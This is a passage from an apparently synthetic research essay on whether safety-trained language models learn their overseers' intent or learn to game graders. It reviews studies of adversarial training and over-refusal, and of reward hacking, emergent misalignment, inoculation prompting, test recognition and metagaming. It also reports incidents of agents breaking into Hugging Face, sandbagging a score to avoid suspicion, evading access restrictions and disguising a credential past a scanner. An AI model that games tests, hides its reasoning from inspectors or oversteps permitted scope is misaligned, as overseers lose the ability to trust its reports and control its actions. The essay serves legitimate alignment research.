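Tamber and colleagues' reward models are also relevant to verdict-modelling policies, because when another model is trained on a reward model's scores, those scores are the verdict. The model in training acts as an adversary, since it gains from any answer that the reward model overrates. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the scores of a reward model hardened against several kinds of attack. Another language model judged its answers better than those of a model trained with the ordinary reward model in about 46% of comparisons, and worse in 39% to 43%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that an adversary can help correct the overseer's verdict as well as the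 policy. If the verdict had fewer regular mistakes, an intent-modelling policy would have fewer exceptions to learn.

Adversarial training has generalised more widely in chat models, but with a sharper limit. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Llama 3 trained with earlier adversarial methods, including latent adversarial training, on 100 harmful requests using several attacks. Four of the attacks succeeded on at most 15% of the requests against any version. One version had trained only on changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model, yet an attack that worked 99% of the time on the original model never worked on it, so what it learned carried over to real text.

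The remaining attack used natural-sounding prompts generated by another kind of language model, and it succeeded on 77% to 94% of the requests. These prompts look less strange than many of the attacks the models withstood. This could be because the models had partly learned to treat strange-looking prompts as suspicious, as Ziegler suspected of the injury filter, but the experiment didn't examine how the models decided.

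Hu and colleagues' own method adds natural-sounding prompts to training, which reduced that attack's success rate to 32%. The model had trained on the same kind of attack, so this result shows the benefit of a wider search, not generalisation to new kinds of attack. Training on the natural-sounding prompts alone reduced the rate to 23%, but a different attack still worked on 88% of requests.

They also varied how many such prompts the model saw for each type of harm. The attack's success rate fell gradually, from 54% with one prompt per type to 22% with sixteen. If training had replaced a list of exceptions with a general understanding of harm, the rate might have dropped suddenly at some point, although sixteen prompts may be too few to cause that.

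*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most apparently new attacks recombine a common set of skills, and that a model trained on varied combinations of those skills generalises strongly to unfamiliar attacks. This is good news for safety, but it doesn't particularly support the idea that modelling the overseer's intent is the simplest way to be robust. If a compact list of skills accounts for nearly all attacks, a model could withstand nearly all of them with a clause for each skill, and if the list is short enough, that patchwork is shorter than a pointer to the overseer's intent.

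Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can still get past most current ones.

### Requests that only sound harmful

Refusals of harmless requests also indicate what the models learned. A model that refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a room has reacted to the word "kill" rather than to what the user wants. A test called XSTest measures this over-refusal using harmless requests worded like harmful ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the original Llama 3 model complied with 66% of these requests, while the adversarially trained versions complied with 44% to 46%. For a larger model, Qwen2.5, compliance fell from 75% to between 39% and 54%, depending on the method.

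A model that had learned which requests its overseers consider harmful, and refused only those, would have no reason to become less helpful here. The drop in helpfulness is therefore evidence against intent modelling and for broad local rules. However, the models may have learned exactly what training rewarded. Training mostly rewarded refusing, and its safeguard for helpfulness used ordinary conversations, which seldom include requests of this sort. An unnecessary refusal is also a harmless mistake by the standard of acceptable behaviour.

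A wrong refusal could mean that a model misunderstood the request, or that it understood but refused anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked inside three chat models to find out. These models had received ordinary safety training, not adversarial training in particular. The researchers recorded a model's activations at the last word of the user's request and again after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. For the activations $h$ at the last word of the request, they computed a score

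$$s=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average for one group of requests and the cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. A positive score means that the model represents the request as more like harmful ones.

At the last word of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. After the closing markers, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Requests that a model wrongly refused usually had negative harmfulness scores, so the model represented them as harmless. Many harmful requests that a model wrongly answered had positive scores. Removing the closing markers made the models refuse less often, and one model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%. This suggests that the decision to refuse depends partly on a fixed feature of the format.

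Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two representations have different effects. They followed harmless requests with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the models normally answered "No". Pushing the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". Without the added question, either push could make a model refuse a harmless request. In Llama 3, the push towards harmfulness caused refusals on up to 94% of requests, but in the other two models it caused far fewer refusals than the push towards refusal.

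The models have a fairly general concept of harm, and in at least one of them it strongly influences refusal, which supports part of the case for a pointer. But other influences can override it in both directions, as when a faulty mechanism overrode a sound one in the models that Rai and colleagues studied. The concept of harm is also narrower than the concept of what an overseer wants. An agent could recognise every harmful deletion without knowing which lunch menus the manager wants to keep.

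The evidence is less clear for harmful requests that the models answered. When Zhao and colleagues used the sign of the score to classify these requests, they identified 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have answered many of these requests because they mistook them for harmless ones. Some persuasion-based attacks also changed the score, so that the model represented a harmful request as harmless.

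In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples to answer harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, yet their harmfulness scores hardly changed. A model's behaviour can therefore reverse without much change in its concept of harm. Training a model to refuse more often could similarly change its behaviour but not its understanding, so a higher refusal rate isn't evidence that the model has learned more about harm.

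### What each policy would do under attack

After enough training on a particular attack, all the rival policies should withstand it. They differ on other inputs, as the following predictions for the file-clearing agent show.

| Policy | New kind of attack that the adversary could have staged | File whose value the manager misjudges | What researchers might find inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-modelling | Withstands it, if it understands the drive | Does what she wants and loses reward | Choices that change when its representation of her wishes changes |
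| Patchwork | Fails if no existing rule covers it | Does whatever its rules happen to imply | Separate mechanisms for different kinds of file |
| Reachable-input proxy | Withstands it, if the search was thorough | Depends on the proxy | A detector, or a single rule that differs from intent |
| Verdict-modelling | Withstands it, if she would notice the failure | Does what earns a good score | Choices that follow its prediction of her score |
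| Deceptively aligned | Withstands it unless it thinks it is safe to defect | Does what earns a good score during training | A separate goal, and reasoning about training |

Bayes' rule shows why known attacks can't decide between these policies. For evidence $E$ and any two of them, $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

If $E$ is success against attacks used in training, both probabilities in the last fraction are close to 1, so the odds don't change, however many such tests the agent passes. A new kind of attack can change them. Suppose an intent-modelling policy would withstand it with probability 0.8 and a patchwork with probability 0.2. Success then multiplies the odds of intent modelling over a patchwork by four, and failure divides them by four. If the model is so weak that even an intent-modelling policy would succeed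 only 30% of the time instead of 80%, failure reduces the odds by only about an eighth. Redwood's filter was probably closer to this second case.

New attacks are much less useful for distinguishing a policy that models the overseer's intent from one that models the overseer's verdicts, since the two differ only where the overseer misjudges a case. The experiments with these language models measured success by people's labels, a fixed rule or another model's score. A policy that aimed only to satisfy those measures would have produced the same results as one that aimed at the purpose behind them.

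## Whether safety-trained language models follow the intention or recognise the test

Language models now face many cases where following the overseer's intent and earning a good verdict require different actions. Developers train them on automatically scored programming tasks, and a model can often pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The file-clearing agent would be reward hacking if it altered the meter that measures free space.

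The evidence in this section shows what capable models do when intent and score conflict, but we can't attribute the good or bad results to adversarial training. Some of the models had no safety training. For the rest, adversarial inputs were at most one part of training that also included ordinary examples, written principles and rewards.

### Good behaviour in chat only

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat. It also began to fake agreement with its training, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, although training had rewarded none of this. Researchers call such broad effects of narrow training emergent misalignment.

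They then gave the model standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes actions. This looks like a reachable-input proxy, since the model did what its overseers wanted on the kind of input that safety training supplied but not elsewhere. But developers can write agentic prompts, unlike inputs that require the factors of RSA-2048, and more varied safety training did reduce the misalignment. The result therefore shows that a narrow search can leave a model misaligned, but not that a wider one would.

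In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. When they asked it open questions, such as how to make money quickly, it almost never gave a misaligned answer. When they also told it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the questions resemble the code in its training, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

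These models resemble gated proxies, and they show how a gate can form without anybody planting it. The training examples called for insecure code in one context and helpful answers in another, so a model had to tell the two contexts apart to do well in both. The gate therefore helped in training, and it doesn't need the special explanation that a gate with no such benefit seemed to need.

The results are also consistent with models having learned separate habits, some for conversation and others for code. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that a single representation of the overseer's wishes produces the good behaviour in chat. These experiments didn't test this, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial.

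### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a task) described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but no longer became broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

The office drive example suggests why it might work. If the manager has said nothing about the free-space meter, an agent that understands her knows she wouldn't want the reading altered, so every reward for altering it trains the agent to disregard her wishes. If she has said that in this exercise she only wants a high reading, however the agent gets it, then altering the meter is what she asked for, and an intent-modelling policy fits her scores without needing an exception.

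On this reading, what a model thinks its overseers want affects what it learns from a reward. This is some of the best evidence that representing intent matters during training. If rewards only strengthened separate habits, a sentence permitting one kind of cheating probably wouldn't affect whether the model later sabotaged safety research.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct program would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained with permission to cheat had about the same misalignment scores as models that had never learned to cheat. But they mention that another team found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested.

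One less flattering explanation is that a fixed training prompt ties whatever the model learns to that prompt, so the misalignment doesn't appear when the prompt is absent. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even arbitrary prompts can have this effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself could trigger misalignment in later tests, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. A model that had understood the permission as a statement of what its overseers wanted shouldn't misbehave when told the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trained its model.

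Dependence on the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts requesting the bad behaviour reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and that some protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong versions of the prompt reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

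Another explanation is that when the prompt already produces a behaviour, training needn't change the model to get it. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the prompt says "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the prompt is gone. A researcher who worked on the technique makes a similar argument in an online discussion of a related paper, also called *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that permission keeps the model obedient by making its instructions match what training rewards. The researcher now thinks that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training needn't strengthen a cheating persona. This explanation wouldn't require the model to represent anybody's wishes.

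Jose and Stastny's main experiment also counts against the idea that models learn from what they believe about intent. Before any training on the programming problems, they trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to praise reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

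The documents did not help, as they should have if a sincere belief that the overseer approves were enough to prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. The belief may also have been too shallow for this to be a real test, since a model can repeat a claim about its overseers without using it when it learns. Either way, what a model says about its overseers' wishes is a poor guide to how those wishes will affect its later training.

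### Training on written principles

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to teach models the reasons for good behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Their method, deliberative alignment, started with written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model read these principles and reasoned about how to apply them in difficult situations. The researchers then trained models to produce similar reasoning and answers without seeing the principles, and rewarded answers that a judge found consistent with them.

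In 26 sets of tests that differed from the training situations, OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. One would expect a drop in new situations if o3 had learned the purpose of the principles. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. By altering this reasoning, the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions rarer and failing to recognise one made them more common. They concluded that recognition might explain part of the improvement.

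A rough calculation shows how much it would have to explain. Let $w$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose that it never acts covertly in those and does so at a fixed rate $c$ in the rest. Its overall rate is then

$$C=(1-w)\,c$$

For recognition alone to reduce $C$ from 13% to 0.4%, the share of unrecognised tests would have to fall to about a thirty-third of its earlier value. If the model recognised 10% of the tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97% afterwards. That is a large increase, so training probably changed more than the model's ability to recognise tests. But the calculation includes recognition that the models did not write down, which the researchers could not observe. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted, whereas the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety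 training. Further adversarial testing still found some misbehaviour.

### Recognition that models don't mention

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for the origin of this recognition in versions of o3 from a stage of training that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. The stage included no alignment tasks, but over its course the share of alignment-test answers in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They use "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that a task doesn't mention.

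Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. The table compares a version from late in the capability stage with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model can falsify records to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| The model learns that a high score will block its release | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |
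| The model can claim to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1%, then 58.3% | Not reported |

In the falsified-records test, metagaming and misconduct both nearly disappeared after safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. They add that a model which guesses wrongly what a grader rewards can correct the guess more easily than it can adopt the intended motive, which is the simplest form of the advantage that a verdict-modelling policy has.

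*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) provides evidence that models can recognise a test without saying so. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations of six models that separates test questions from ordinary users' messages. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen test question scored as more test-like along this direction than a randomly chosen user message more than 70% of the time. When the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the activations hardly predicted which answers would mention one. But when the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the "test" end of the direction, the models mentioned tests more often.

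This makes a model's failure to mention a test weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. However, test questions differ from users' messages in topic and style, so the direction may partly track how a question is worded. A model can also represent a difference without it affecting the model's behaviour, just as it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

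To tell intent-following from verdict-modelling, researchers need to set the two in conflict without the model noticing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed. The first copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should be more honest, and if it follows the grader, the second should be.

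In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 from the capability stage broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. In comparisons of coding style, Højmark and colleagues measure such differences in log-odds. If $R_G$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't, and $R_D$ is the rate when their preferences are reversed, then

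$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_G}{1-R_G}-\log\frac{R_D}{1-R_D}$$

For the promises, this gives about 4.2 for the late version and 0.75 for the early one. Believing that the grader wanted the task done therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 earlier on.

This is the clearest evidence in this section that training on scores can produce verdict-modelling. The effect also appeared when the conflict was over harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. It grew over training when the grader was one of the two parties, but changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack increased its tendency to follow the grader from 33 percentage points to 86 in a choice between two ways of writing code.

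The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment can't show what such training would have left in place. The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. Most of the difference came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A model might also treat the grader as better evidence of what the company wants than its leaders' speeches, as an employee might judge a firm by what it pays bonuses for. The model would then be trying to follow the developer's intent but misjudging it. Højmark and colleagues also show examples in which models identified the conflict itself as a test and sided with users or leadership for that reason. Where this happens, the method would understate how much a model cares about its score.

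In the online discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. The critic notes that some annoying habits of current models continue after the user makes clear they are unwelcome. A model that was trying to please its user, or even a judge standing in for the user, would stop. Such habits look more like a patchwork of reflexes. One of the metagaming researchers replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the experiment with opposing documents, and the critic accepts that result. A reflex to finish every task would have persisted despite the documents about honesty, but the late version's rate of broken promises fell to 9%. The same model could have reflexes in everyday use and pursue scores more flexibly on tasks that resemble its training. The two sides seem closer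 to agreeing on this than their tone suggests.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal correct answers. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

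The instructions said that only one approach to each task would count, and the agents recognised that the break-in was unethical and outside their permitted scope, so a failure to understand the overseer can't explain what they did. They also put great effort into satisfying a check that they wrongly believed the scorer would make, as one would expect of policies that model the verdict but get it wrong.

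But some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which a policy that only maximised its own score wouldn't do. Wijk and colleagues report a general inclination to help peers, and an OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, using one of the two models involved in the break-in. They warn that these agents made errors and may have described the participants too charitably.

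Højmark and colleagues cite a smaller case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its reasoning covered how a possible inspector would react as well as what would score well. A deceptively aligned policy would do the same, but so would a policy optimising only for a good verdict on this one task. This is also a single episode, noticed because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often such reasoning occurs.

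OpenAI reported other breaches of scope in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, a model had improved on a public benchmark, and staff told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions said to post results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. It may have followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. That would explain why it tried to post in public, but it explains less well why the model kept going when it met a plainly deliberate barrier.

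Forgetting instructions is another possible cause. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. In a separate case, a model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, and told its user that it was doing so. A model that had learned to treat every obstacle as part of the task would have had no reason to hide this, unlike one that hoped to avoid a bad verdict from the user.

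OpenAI paused the model's use, turned the failures into new adversarial tests and improved the model's performance on them. It reports that this made the model safer in later use, as advocates of adversarial training would hope. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers can turn only the misbehaviour they catch into tests, so repeated rounds may favour models that misbehave when they expect nobody to notice. If the office manager made a practice drive out of every bad deletion she discovered, the agent could do well on all of them by learning either which files she wants or which deletions she discovers.
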